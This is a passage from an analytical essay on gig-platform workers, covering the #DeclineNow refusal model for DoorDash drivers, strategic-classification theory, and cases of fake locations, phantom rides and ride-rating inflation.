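Some of these values have firmer support than others. The 30 minutes comes from data that the labour group Working Washington collected from DoorDash drivers, and the $0.25 comes from forum posts. Sigg and colleagues found no documented figure for the number of orders per hour, so they estimated it.

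When an order arrives, the app offers it for $4 to a randomly chosen idle driver. If that driver declines, the app adds $0.25 and again picks at random from all the idle drivers, including the one who just declined. This continues until a driver accepts.

Let q be the share of participants among the idle drivers. The offer has to rise Z times before a participant will accept, where

Z = (τ − r)/δ = (7 − 4)/0.25 = 12.

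A participant gets the order only if the app picks participants 13 times in a row, with the first 12 picks declined and the last accepted at $7. The probability of this is q^(Z+1), or q^13. Participants get only about 0.01% of the orders if they make up half of the idle drivers, and about 25% if they make up 90%, because a single pick of a non-participant ends the auction.

Non-participants take the remaining orders, often for more than $4. Given that a non-participant accepts, the expected rise is

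the sum, over z from 0 to Z, of zδ × q^z(1 − q)/(1 − q^(Z+1)),

where z is the number of refusals before the order reaches that driver. This comes to about $0.25 when q is 0.5, and about $1.14 when q is 0.9. Sigg and colleagues call it the spillover effect.

The share q is usually higher than α when there are more drivers than the work requires. Non-participants accept any job they are offered and are soon busy, which leaves a higher proportion of participants among the drivers still waiting. If half of 60 drivers take part, participants make up around 86% of the idle drivers in a typical minute.

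### When drivers are scarce

Since one order arrives each minute and takes 30 minutes, 30 drivers can handle all the work. Sigg and colleagues define undersupply as N ≤ b, or 30 drivers or fewer in this example. Each driver then gets a new order as soon as they finish the last one, so the app never has more than one idle driver to choose from. If that driver is a participant, the app has to keep raising its offer to them until it reaches $7.

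Participants and non-participants both complete n/b = 2 orders an hour, but participants earn $7 for each order and non-participants $4. The benefit of taking part is

(n/b)(τ − r) = 2 × $3 = $6 an hour.

Each driver earns more by declining jobs, whatever the others do. After costs, a driver who declines keeps $6.80 an hour, compared with $0.80 for a driver who doesn't. Free riding gains nothing, because no other driver is idle to refuse an order first and push up its price.

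The result depends on the model's assumptions that the 12 refusals take no time and that no customer cancels while waiting for a driver to accept. A real company could also drop the order, or send it to a driver further away, well before the offer reached $7.

### When there are too many drivers

An oversupply of workers changes who gains from declining jobs. Suppose 60 drivers share enough work to keep 30 busy. If they all accept every offer, each makes one delivery an hour and keeps $0.40 after costs.

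If 10% of these drivers begin declining, they get practically no orders and earn nothing, because somebody else almost always accepts first. Free riders' earnings rise to $0.51 an hour. About $0.04 of the increase comes from having fewer drivers to compete with, and the other $0.07 from higher pay on orders that participants have refused. If half take part, the equations give roughly $1.00 an hour for participants and $2.40 for free riders. Both groups earn more than the original $0.40, but any one participant could earn more by accepting every order. If 90% take part, participants make just over $3 an hour and free riders slightly more.

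Sigg and colleagues prove that average pay across all drivers rises regardless of the size of the group or the total number of drivers. In the model, refusals never reduce the number of deliveries, every delivery pays at least $4, and some pay more. But the average includes the free riders, who collect the entire increase in the example with 10% taking part.

They also work out when participation pays better than free riding despite oversupply. It is sufficient that

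N/b < 1/(1 − α) × [1 − α(r + R − k)/((1 − α)(τ − k) + α(r − k))],

where k is the cost of a delivery and R is the spillover averaged over all orders, counting those that participants take as zero. The limit is stricter when fewer drivers take part. With half of them declining and the values above, it allows roughly 40 drivers for 30 drivers' worth of work.

When oversupply is slight, the drivers therefore face a situation like the stag hunt at the airport, since a driver gains by joining a large group but loses by joining a small one. But DoorDash drivers wait in their cars all over a city and cannot see what the others are doing.

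National membership is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough. DoorDash reported more than six million drivers in 2022, so 40,000 members would be well under 1% of them, but a driver competes only with those nearby. Sigg and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the app considers only ten idle drivers for each order. Participants did somewhat better than in the basic model, and a smaller share of drivers had to take part to make participation worthwhile. This is consistent with the group's claim to have had an effect in the Lehigh Valley. Lindsey Cameron, a management scholar interviewed in McCarty Carino's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* (2021), also thought the tactic could work in very small areas, but doubted that it would last.

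### Working in shifts

Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants could reduce oversupply themselves by working in shifts, with only one shift on the road at a time. Suppose 48 of the 60 drivers take part and split into two shifts of 24. With the 12 non-participants, 36 drivers are available at any time, and the number of drivers for each one needed falls from 2 to 1.2.

The drawback is that participants now make up 67% of the drivers on the road instead of 80%, so an order is more likely to reach someone who will accept it early. In the simulations, shifts helped only when the group was large enough to make up for this, and more crowded markets required larger groups.

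In this example, the equations put participants' pay at about $2.70 an hour without shifts and just over $5 with them. With shifts, participants work only half the hours, so they take home about as much as before but gain free time, which they could spend working for another app. They also now earn more per hour on the road than the free riders, which removes the temptation to leave the group.

Working in shifts takes much more organisation than declining jobs. A driver can apply the $7 rule alone, but a shift system needs a timetable and some assurance that people will stay at home when it isn't their turn. If the higher pay attracts outsiders to the empty hours, the participants gain nothing by staying at home.

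### The drivers' own comparison

Drivers in a Facebook group compared the two strategies in practice, and Lee published the results on her blog. According to Vice, those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, or $0.68 a mile, while those who declined selectively earned $21.15 an hour, or $1.26 a mile. The figures for each strategy cover a little over nine hours of work.

The difference looks even greater after expenses. #DeclineNow estimated driving costs at the IRS rate of $0.575 a mile. On that basis, drivers who accepted everything kept about $1.90 an hour and selective drivers about $11.50, though Lee pointed out that actual costs vary by driver.

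Sigg and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence that #DeclineNow works. It is reasonable evidence that drivers can earn more by being selective, but it does not test whether joint refusals raise the pay offered. Nothing indicates that the organisers assigned drivers to the two groups at random, so the selective drivers may have been more experienced, or have worked in better areas or at better times. A few generous tips could also shift an average over nine hours.

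Even with random assignment, a single driver who picked better jobs would produce the same gap if nobody else declined any. Because workers depend so heavily on tips, picking jobs is very likely to have this effect. Gonczarowski and colleagues cite 2022 figures for Boston, Chicago and Seattle, where delivery workers netted an average of $9.87 an hour with tips and $0.48 without. They also mention a courier in Philadelphia who declined 75% of orders, waited in wealthy neighbourhoods and claimed to make as much as $45 an hour. Levy rejected about 99% of offers, going through the poor ones quickly to find enough good ones to stay busy. Workers can gain in this way even if the app never raises the pay for an order after a refusal.

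The size of the gap also suggests that it came mostly from drivers choosing better-paying orders. At two deliveries an hour, an extra $8.74 an hour is $4.37 a delivery. If refusals had added all of that in steps of $0.25, other drivers would have had to refuse each order the selective drivers took 17 or 18 more times than the orders that went to the drivers who accepted everything. The two groups also drove similar distances each hour, about 17 and 18 miles, so the selective drivers were evidently finding trips that paid more per mile.

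Comparing decliners with accepters is also a poor way to measure a collective effect. If refusals raise pay, drivers who accept everything get some of the increase, which narrows the gap between the groups. A better test would vary the share of decliners between similar towns, or between weeks in the same town, and record base pay without tips for all drivers. Drivers don't have the data for such a test, though DoorDash does.

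### New drivers and longer waits

The model keeps the number of drivers fixed, but higher pay attracts more of them. Seattle provided a large test of this in January 2024, when a city law required apps to offer base pay of at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile for each delivery, and never less than $5. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) uses records from an app that drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. It compares drivers who had mostly worked in Seattle before the law with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, where delivery pay rules had not changed.

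Garin, Kovak and An (2026) report in *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired*, a summary of the research, that base pay per delivery rose from about $5 to more than $12 after the law. The apps added customer fees, and some made tipping harder. Lower tips offset more than a third of the increase. From the second month, drivers who had been consistently active before the law completed 20% to 30% fewer deliveries than they otherwise would have. They spent about as much time on the apps, but their waits between jobs nearly doubled, growing by around five minutes. Newcomers were making most of the city's deliveries within three months, and the established drivers' monthly earnings returned to their old level.

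An and colleagues explain this with a model in which anyone can join, so drivers keep arriving until the longer wait for each job cancels the higher pay. An and colleagues also cite research on Uber, where increases in pay per trip attracted more drivers and lengthened waits until hourly earnings returned to their earlier level.

If drivers enforced a $7 minimum themselves and it worked, more people would likewise sign up, and oversupply would grow until taking part was no longer worthwhile. The comparison with Seattle is imperfect because the law there covered every delivery at once, and the apps passed much of the cost on to customers, who ordered less. #DeclineNow would have raised pay only on the worst orders, and probably by less, so it might have attracted fewer newcomers. But it had no way to keep them out, and Sigg and colleagues' proof that average pay always rises does not apply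 once the number of drivers can grow.

Dubal made a similar point in 2021, when she told Bloomberg News that the company would offer bonuses to new drivers who knew nothing of the campaign. Such drivers accept low offers without meaning to undermine anyone. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing in Britain, identifies oversupply as a problem in ride-hailing too, and warns that reducing it could leave some drivers without work.

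### The cost of a low acceptance rate

In the model, declining offers does not affect a driver's chance of getting the next one. Deliveroo says that past rejections in its own system affect neither the number of offers a rider gets nor the fees. But An and colleagues, describing delivery apps in general, write that drivers who turn down tasks typically get fewer and less desirable offers afterwards.

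DoorDash rewards drivers for accepting offers. In 2021 a driver had to accept at least 70% of offers to become a "Top Dasher". Vice reported that Top Dashers could work when the app was limiting the number of drivers, and that they got priority for new orders. DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program* describes a later scheme in which drivers need a minimum acceptance rate, which varies by area, to get priority for the highest-paying orders.

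DoorDash has since begun to replace the fixed minimum with a points system. In the pilot version, described in *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible*, drivers could earn up to 25 points for accepting offers, 35 for completing the orders they accepted, 30 for being on time and 10 for customer ratings. Silver status required 60 points, Gold 65 and Platinum 75. A driver could therefore lose 25 points in total and still reach Platinum, so one who earned no points for acceptance needed full marks for everything else.

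DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* lists six factors in the current version, including acceptance rate and the number of orders in the past 30 days. Drivers may still decline any order. But Platinum drivers get priority on all offers and can expect the shortest average waits, followed by Gold, Silver and then everyone else. Higher status also improves a driver's chance of seeing the best-paid orders, with tips counted as part of the pay.

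This makes both ways of gaining from refusal less profitable. A driver who declines many orders in the hope of finding well-tipped ones falls behind others in the queue for those orders. And if the drivers with the highest acceptance rates see low-paying orders first, they are likely to take them before anyone has pushed up the pay. In the terms of strategic classification, DoorDash has raised the manipulation cost without forbidding anything. It is unclear how much a driver loses by having a lower status, because DoorDash does not publish average earnings or waiting times for each level.

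Where the points system applies, drivers can also go online at any time instead of waiting for the app to let them in. DoorDash acknowledges that this can increase competition for offers, but says drivers with higher status will still spend less time waiting. In an oversupplied market, that shorter wait is a strong reason to accept a $4 order. New drivers get special perks for their first 50 deliveries whatever their rating, so they have less to lose by declining orders, but they are also the least likely to have heard of the $7 rule.

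## False locations and fake orders: changing the signal without changing the work

Some workers have made an app record something false, such as a driver's presence at a place where there was only a phone, or a ride that carried no passenger. By contrast, when a driver logs off at Reagan National or a courier declines a $4 order, the app correctly records that the driver is unavailable or that the courier refused the order.

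Theorists distinguish gaming a decision rule, which changes what the system observes but not the fact that the observation stands for, from improvement, which changes both. Gaming doesn't require a false record. Drivers who log off together are also gaming the system, because the number of available drivers falls while the number in the car park stays the same.

### Studying and cheating

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model how people divide limited effort between gaming and improvement. In their main example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both by studying, or by cheating on the test and copying the homework.

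Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to their homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score. Studying raises either score more slowly, but matching an hour of it would take 40 minutes of cheating and another 40 of copying. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student chooses to study.

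Now suppose cheating and copying become easier, and each adds 6 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of each and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can get the student to spend all their effort on studying only if

s_T/c_T + s_H/c_H ≥ 1,

where s_T and s_H are the points that an hour of study adds to the test and the homework, and c_T and c_H are the points that an hour of cheating or copying adds. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. When it is below 1, no grading scheme that rewards higher scores will work, however cleverly the teacher weights them.

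If a platform uses a single feature, workers have reason to choose honest work only if it raises that feature at least as fast as faking does. A second feature helps if real work raises both and each trick raises only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. The restaurant could pay for good reviews or for people to check in, but serving better food would improve both measures.

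### Why the distinction needs causal knowledge

The teacher already knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't, but decision-makers often lack such knowledge. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Better engineers contribute more. If contributing improves people's skills, applicants who contribute more to get the job also become better engineers. If skill only leads people to contribute, the extra contributions are gaming. The company's past applications could show the same correlation between skill and contributions in either case.

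Let Y be the quality the decision-maker cares about. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If this is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say that it encourages gaming.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose a procedure finds such a rule whenever one exists and reports failure when none does. It could be used on two directly linked variables, such as contributions and skill, to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. Contributions cause skill if the procedure finds a rule, and skill causes contributions if it reports failure. Data from passive observation generally cannot settle which causes which.

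The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. It does not rule out good incentives, since a company can run experiments. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes methods that learn from people's responses to published rules, but notes that these methods do not yet cover yes-or-no decisions.

A rule can also encourage improvement without rewarding a cause directly. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the rule scores people only on a consequence of quality, but they find it easier to raise the cause and the consequence together than to fake the consequence alone. A bonus for completed rides works similarly as long as finding a real passenger is easier than faking one.

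### Rides without passengers

*What chats with cab drivers tell us about the taxi aggregation business* (Business Today, 2016) recounts a conversation with an Indian driver who kept four or five phones in the car and used one to book a ride when passengers ran out. Fares of 1,700 rupees in a day earned a bonus of 4,000 rupees, but a driver could be at 1,680 rupees near midnight with little hope of another passenger.

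The driver changed one feature, the day's recorded fares. Because the driver was also the passenger, the fare came back, less any commission, so the driver gave up a few rupees and risked discovery for a bonus worth 200 times the missing fare. The bonus had presumably encouraged real work all day, and encouraged gaming only once finding a real passenger became harder than faking one. The interview is a frank first-hand account, but it covers only one driver's habits.

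Business Insider, citing the *Economic Times* and unnamed sources, reported that drivers for Uber and its Indian rival Ola got friends to book the minimum number of rides needed for a bonus. In Bengaluru, police arrested a group of Ola drivers and alleged that they had bought 500 SIM cards under false names to book rides, and used an app to simulate the journeys. The scale of this operation is only alleged, and Inc42's *Bengaluru Drivers That Duped Ola “For Lakhs” With Fake Location Apps Arrested* pointed out that the police account of how the drivers profited did not fit Ola's weekly payment system.

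*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) presents such tactics in India and Nigeria as a response to companies that abruptly cut bonuses once they dominated the market. In Business Insider's account, the cheating came first, and Uber responded by cutting its bonus for a 12-hour day from 3,500 to 3,000 rupees. Both could be true, since a lower bonus reduces what drivers earn honestly and may push more of them to cheat.

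For Nigeria, Leslie and colleagues cite Quartz's *Uber drivers in Lagos are using a fake GPS app*, but the article describes a different practice. In 2017, drivers in Lagos used an app to simulate a journey before the passenger got in, and Uber added the fake trip to the real one. The drivers falsified one feature, the distance travelled, and the passenger paid for it. They usually added 1,000 to 2,000 naira ($3 to $6), but one admitted charging 10,000 for a trip that should have cost 3,000. Drivers blamed Uber's 40% cut in base fares that May. The driver who admitted the overcharge also owed the car's owner weekly payments.

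This case is better supported than most because Uber (2018) confirmed that "certain drivers" had used such an app and that customers had paid wrong fares as a result. Uber did not confirm one driver's claim that every Uber driver in the city used it.

Lagos drivers also hide real trips from the app. According to The Conversation's *Ride-hailing in Lagos*, a summary of doctoral research that included interviews with 25 drivers, drivers persuade passengers to cancel a trip in the app and then drive them anyway for a lower fare. The app records the cancellation as the passenger's, so the driver avoids a penalty and can collect a cancellation fee.

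*Your Order, Their Labor* (Sun, 2019) and *The Emergence of Algorithmic Solidarity* (Yu, Treré and Bonini, 2022) document couriers in China who worked with restaurants to place fake orders and so qualify for bonus pay. A courier acting alone would have to buy a meal nobody wanted, but a restaurant that agrees not to cook it removes most of that cost. Both studies are qualitative, so they can show that this happened but not how many orders were fake.

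### Phones in trees

Drivers can also fake where they are. *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (Soper, 2020) reported that people were leaving phones in trees near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago suburbs. The drivers worked through Amazon Flex, an app for deliveries in drivers' own cars. The app offered urgent jobs, lasting 15 to 45 minutes, to drivers it detected nearby, and it could locate a phone to within about 20 feet. A phone by the shop door therefore got an offer before one in a car parked a block away. Drivers linked their own phones to the ones in the tree and waited close by.

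The drivers changed their phones' distance from the shop, which was a proxy for how soon they could collect an order. Since they were nearby anyway, customers probably lost little. The main victims were other drivers, who missed out on jobs worth about $15 each because of a difference in position that hardly affected delivery.

Bloomberg reviewed photos and video of drivers linking their phones to those in the trees, which is strong evidence that the practice existed. The evidence about its organiser is weaker, though drivers believed that an intermediary ran the scheme and charged for access. Roberts (2020), in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees*, put the intermediary's share at $8 of an $18 hourly wage. In Soper's original report, however, these figures describe someone who accepts a job at $18 an hour and pays $10 to a driver who lacks a licence or permission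 to work. The $8 may therefore pay for the use of an eligible account rather than a better location.

Within days, drivers several miles from Whole Foods shops were getting more offers and the phones near one shop had disappeared, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*. Amazon would not say whether it had changed its system. A Tennessee driver who lived next to a Whole Foods had received offers every morning, but these stopped too, although the driver had apparently not faked anything.

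Drivers could also get closer honestly, by parking outside the shop. Whether this is improvement or gaming depends on what Y measures in Miller and colleagues' definition. Waiting there improves Y if Y is how soon this driver could collect an order, but if Y is how soon the order leaves the shop, waiting helps only when nobody else is as close. If a dozen drivers are already outside, one more changes who earns the money but doesn't get any customer's food delivered faster.

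Waiting also caused problems for Amazon, which in June 2020 discouraged Flex drivers from waiting in Whole Foods car parks, where they were taking customers' spaces. A person familiar with the system told Bloomberg that Amazon could stop making offers to drivers right beside a shop, but that deliveries would then take longer. Being near the shop therefore had some value, even if being 20 feet closer made no difference.

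### Modified apps in Indonesia

Drivers for the Indonesian company Gojek can buy software that changes what the app records or does. *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party 'Tuyul' Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions* (Qadri, 2021) describes an underground market for this software that had grown over six years. The apps are named after a child-like spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals for its master. The most popular kind faked a phone's location. According to *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (2025), Indonesian drivers trying to reach bonus targets use these apps to appear closer to passengers and get more requests.

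The developers and sellers of the apps did most of the organising, and drivers were their customers. Qadri drew on doctoral fieldwork and interviews with drivers who feared losing their jobs if named, so the account is good evidence of why drivers buy the apps, but it doesn't show how much they gain. Gojek says that modified apps do not do what their sellers claim and put users' security at risk. The company has an interest in saying so, though a driver has little recourse if an illicit app turns out to be useless.

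One unauthorised app accepted jobs automatically, and Gojek later added the same function to its official app as "autobid". A company's ban on a tool therefore does not prove that the tool makes the service worse. Miller and colleagues observe that people usually judge gaming from the operator's point of view, and they cite research arguing that users can have legitimate reasons to take some control of a system.

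A false location could make dispatch more accurate. Suppose two drivers are on opposite sides of a railway line. The app picks the one nearer to the passenger in a straight line, who then has to make a long detour to the crossing. If the other driver had falsely reported a position closer to the passenger, that position would have implied a more accurate arrival time, and the app would have chosen the driver who could get there first.

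Such errors are plausible in Jakarta. In *Seeing like a driver*, Qadri and D'Ignazio (2022) found that drivers there use their own knowledge when they reach the limits of the platforms' view of the city. *Seeing like a Driver/Seeing like a Platform* (D'Ignazio, 2023), another account of this research, criticises the assumption that drivers are interchangeable dots on a map. The Gojek drivers Yuniar had interviewed earlier, in *You have not arrived*, found digital maps frustrating.

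This research makes it likely that some false locations correct mistakes, but it doesn't show how many. The reports about bonuses suggest that drivers often have other reasons. Software that detects fake locations would flag both drivers correcting the map and drivers jumping the queue. To tell them apart, Gojek would have to find out whether the false locations lengthened or shortened passengers' waits, which is the causal question that Miller and colleagues say nobody can avoid.

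### How shared tools lower the cost

These cases suggest that manipulation costs depend heavily on what other workers have already done, whereas basic strategic classification treats them as fixed. Someone has to discover that an app will accept a false location and write software to supply one, but this only has to happen once. Suppose that work costs K, shared equally among n users, and each user also bears a cost c in money, effort and risk. The total cost per user is then K/n + c, which approaches c as n grows.

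Drivers in Lagos used an existing app, made for developers to test location features. One driver told Quartz that newcomers were asking colleagues to teach them how to use it. Drivers also shared tricks in Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram groups, according to The Conversation. Lin reports in *Singaporean drivers caught gaming the system* that sellers in Singapore advertised altered versions of the Gojek and Grab apps on a hacking forum. These versions could fake a location, bypass identity checks and cancel jobs without a penalty.

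Software can also make a large lie as easy as a small one. The university that counted books at home could protect itself by raising its cut-off, because families had to pay for each extra book. Suppose a company now rents families as many books as they want for a flat fee equal to half the value of admission. Wherever the university sets the cut-off, every family below it gains by renting, and the university can no longer learn anything about a home from the number of books in it. A driver with an app that fakes location is in much the same position, because moving a dot on the map ten kilometres costs the driver no more than moving it ten metres.

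In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a shared tool raises what students gain by cheating from 3 points an hour to 6. The teacher's grading scheme used to work, and now it doesn't, even though the teacher hasn't changed anything.

Faking journeys can become harder again just as suddenly. When Taxify, Uber's main rival in Lagos, made its drivers update their app, the false journeys stopped working on Taxify. A driver told Quartz that if Uber blocked the tool too, "another one will come out". Uber said that it warned and permanently deactivated accounts linked to fraud, but the driver who had admitted overcharging said that pressing a button dismissed the app's warnings about a fake location.

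Amazon Flex's *Helping you get more delivery blocks by removing bots* (2024) reports that in six months the company stopped more than 200 million attempts by bots to book delivery shifts. This number is a poor measure of how many drivers cheat, because one bot can try thousands of times, but it shows how little effort each attempt takes. Amazon responded by showing users whose behaviour looked automated a short puzzle, which takes a person a few seconds and can stop a bot altogether.

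Faking a signal is also easier for some workers than for others, for reasons unrelated to how well they drive. A driver in the right WhatsApp group can fake a journey right away, while one outside it may not know that anyone does. A Flex driver who had seen the phones in the trees but not used them complained to Soper that Amazon "knows about it" but "does nothing".

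## Ratings that stop telling workers apart

Workers can't set their own ratings the way a driver can fake a location with an app, but they can influence the ratings customers give. Customers also have their own reasons for giving more stars than they think the work deserves. If enough of them do, good and poor workers end up with nearly the same score.

The score matters because platforms use it to hand out work. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman (2022) studied a ride-hailing company and a freelance marketplace, which they gave the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. On RideHail, as on Uber, drivers with a low average could lose their accounts, while those with a high average were matched with passengers faster and got perks such as lower commissions. On FindWork, ratings affected a freelancer's place in search results, and clients could hide anyone below a score they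 chose.

### Nine years of rising scores

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines scores on a large online labour market where clients hire people for remote tasks such as programming, design and data entry. After each contract, the client rates the worker from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including skills, quality and communication, and the site combines these ratings into one score.

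The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that increase came in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect 5 grew from 33% to 85%, and scores of 3 or less nearly disappeared. Filippas and colleagues also found rising scores in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

Ratings could have risen because the work improved. Good workers may have joined and poor ones left, or clients may have become better at choosing. Filippas and colleagues use the term "reputation inflation" only for the part of a rise that comes from raters giving higher scores without being more satisfied. To measure it, they needed a second measure of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation.

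The researchers used clients' written comments to measure the inflation. A lukewarm comment harms a worker less than a low score, because future clients can't sort workers by the tone of their reviews. The researchers trained a model to predict a client's score from the comment, using only the earliest quarter of their data, then applied it to later comments. The predicted and actual averages both started at 3.96. By early 2016, the model predicted an average of 4.25, while the actual average was 4.86. Warmer comments therefore explain 0.29 of the 0.90 increase, and the other 0.61, or about 68%, is inflation.

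Training the model on a larger sample from later years lowered the estimate to about 57%. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put it at no less than 35% to 45%. Inflation evidently explains much of the rise, but its exact share depends on the method.

The method also relies on words keeping their meaning. The researchers checked this without a model by comparing the scores that accompanied identical phrases. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If clients also became more generous in their comments, the method underestimates inflation.

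Filippas and colleagues then found the same rise among first-time and experienced clients, among new and experienced workers, and in both first and repeat contracts between a given client and worker. It also appeared in jobs under $100, in jobs over $1,000, and in each of the two most common kinds of task. Repeat hiring or a change in the mix of jobs is therefore unlikely to have caused the increase. Higher scores for new workers could still mean that each year's newcomers were better than the previous year's. The comments are better evidence against this explanation, since better work should also have earned warmer comments.

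### Kindness, fear and pressure

Clients might overrate poor work because they fear the worker's anger or don't want to damage someone's livelihood. The site already prevented the simplest kind of retaliation, answering a bad rating with another, by hiding the two sides' ratings of each other until both had submitted them or 14 days had passed.

The site later added a private question asking clients whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other clients. About 15% of clients answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less during the same period. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars.

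A client can have reasons not to rehire a competent worker, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the public scores were insincere. The trend over time is stronger evidence. In June 2014 the site began asking for a private score from 0 to 10 instead, and over the next nine months the average private score fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly.

In March 2015 the site began showing future clients each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private scores began to rise immediately, but the comments became only slightly more positive. On average, the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred analysis, which compares each client's ratings before and after the change, the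 gap grew by 0.07 points at first and by another 0.01 each month.

These changes are small on a ten-point scale, and there was no comparison group because the new policy applied to every client at once. But fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain them, because workers couldn't identify the rater. Filippas and colleagues conclude that much of the inflation comes from raters' reluctance to harm workers. They acknowledge another possibility, that workers started telling clients how much the private score now mattered. The ratings alone don't show whether a client gave in to such a plea or was being kind.

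A company may also want high scores. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) presents a model in which an accurate reputation system is expensive to maintain, and the platform's own incentives are enough to inflate ratings. The model doesn't fit the labour market very well, since the site introduced private feedback to get more candid ratings. It could still apply to companies that make no such effort.

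### When a low score becomes rare

Filippas and colleagues set out the rater's choice in a model. A client who has received bad work gets a benefit b from reporting it truthfully. A bad rating lowers the worker's future pay by Δw, and the client feels a share c of that loss, whether as guilt or because the worker complains. The client gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw.

Δw depends on whether other clients rate honestly. With the illustrative values that Filippas and colleagues use, half the workers are good and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the rest succeed at 20%. A success is worth $1, and the next client pays a worker the value they expect to get. If all clients are honest, a worker earns $0.68 after a good rating and $0.32 after a bad one, a difference of $0.36. If almost every dissatisfied client lies, clients learn little from a good rating and pay only $0.50 after one, so the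 difference shrinks to $0.18.

In this version, inflation slows as it proceeds, because a bad rating harms the worker less as good ratings lose their value. When Filippas and colleagues explain inflation in words, however, they argue that it reinforces itself. Once high scores are normal, they say, a mediocre one harms the worker more, which makes clients even less willing to give it.

An extension of the model comes closer to this account by adding disasters, which only low-quality workers cause and clients always report. As clients stop reporting ordinary failures, a bad rating increasingly suggests a disaster, and workers who receive one earn less.

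### A cut-off of 4.6

An invented example shows how inflation affects a platform that removes workers with low scores. Suppose good workers satisfy 90% of their clients and poor workers satisfy 70%. Satisfied clients give 5 stars and dissatisfied ones give 3. The platform removes anyone whose average over their last 20 jobs is below 4.6, so a worker can get at most four low ratings and stay. Good workers get two on average and poor workers get six. Because the number varies by chance, 96% of the good workers keep their accounts, compared with 24% of the poor ones.

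Now suppose three out of four dissatisfied clients give 5 stars instead of 3. The typical average rises from 4.8 to 4.95 for good workers and from 4.4 to 4.85 for poor ones. Nearly all workers now pass the cut-off, although their work hasn't changed. The platform could raise the cut-off to 4.9, but workers could then get only one low rating without falling below it, and luck would matter more. The last column of the table assumes half of the workers were good to begin with.

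| Clients | Cut-off | Good workers who stay | Poor workers who stay | Good workers as a share of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.6 | 96% | 24% | 80% |
| Lenient | 4.6 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Lenient | 4.9 | 91% | 55% | 62% |

The platform would need about 80 jobs from each worker to separate the two groups as well as before, because it would take that many to produce the same two and six low ratings. This is a bigger problem for a freelancer with a dozen contracts than for an Uber driver, whose average covers 500 trips.

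In performative prediction terms, the distribution of scores has shifted since the platform began using them, so a cut-off that suited the old distribution no longer works. A new cut-off can correct for the higher average but cannot recover the low ratings that clients no longer give. The example also differs from standard strategic classification, in which people change their own features, because here the client changes the worker's score.

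To look for this loss of information, Filippas and colleagues divided each quarter's variation in scores into consistent differences between workers and a remainder, which they treat as noise. The remainder grew from 32% of the variation at the start to 70% at the end. This calculation assumes that the spread of workers' abilities stayed the same. The remainder would also grow if workers did more jobs each quarter, because a worker's ratings tend to be closer to their average when there are two of them than when there are ten. The researchers got similar results with different minimum numbers of jobs, which makes this less likely to explain the whole increase.

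Rewards for top scores could make the problem worse. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their displayed rating, and buyers who know that they do. In the model, once the bonus for a perfect score is large enough, increasing it further makes ratings less informative, because more sellers move to the top and the other scores become rarer.

Suppose half of all sellers are good, but 60% of sellers with an honest rating of 4.9 are good. With a huge bonus, nearly everyone displays 5.0, so only about half of the sellers with a perfect score are good. Of the few still showing 4.9, 60% are good, so a buyer who understands this should prefer them but will hardly ever find one. This assumes that good and poor sellers with the same honest rating can cheat equally easily. If poor sellers had more trouble getting fake praise, a high score would still be some evidence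 that a seller is good.

### Asking for five stars

Workers also try to influence their own scores. In 2019 Mohammad Jarrahi and Will Sutherland described freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for remote work, who spent considerable time learning how its ratings and policies worked. Some asked clients for particular scores, and some moved jobs off the platform.

Cameron and Rahman describe such tactics in more detail, drawing on interviews with workers and customers, their own work on the platforms, and message records from 200 FindWork projects. Before starting a job, some freelancers asked customers to promise five stars, and one offered a very low bid in return for a perfect rating. Freelancers in *Algorithms and their Affordances* (2023), a study of how online workers handle their scores, also reported accepting lower pay in exchange for good reviews.

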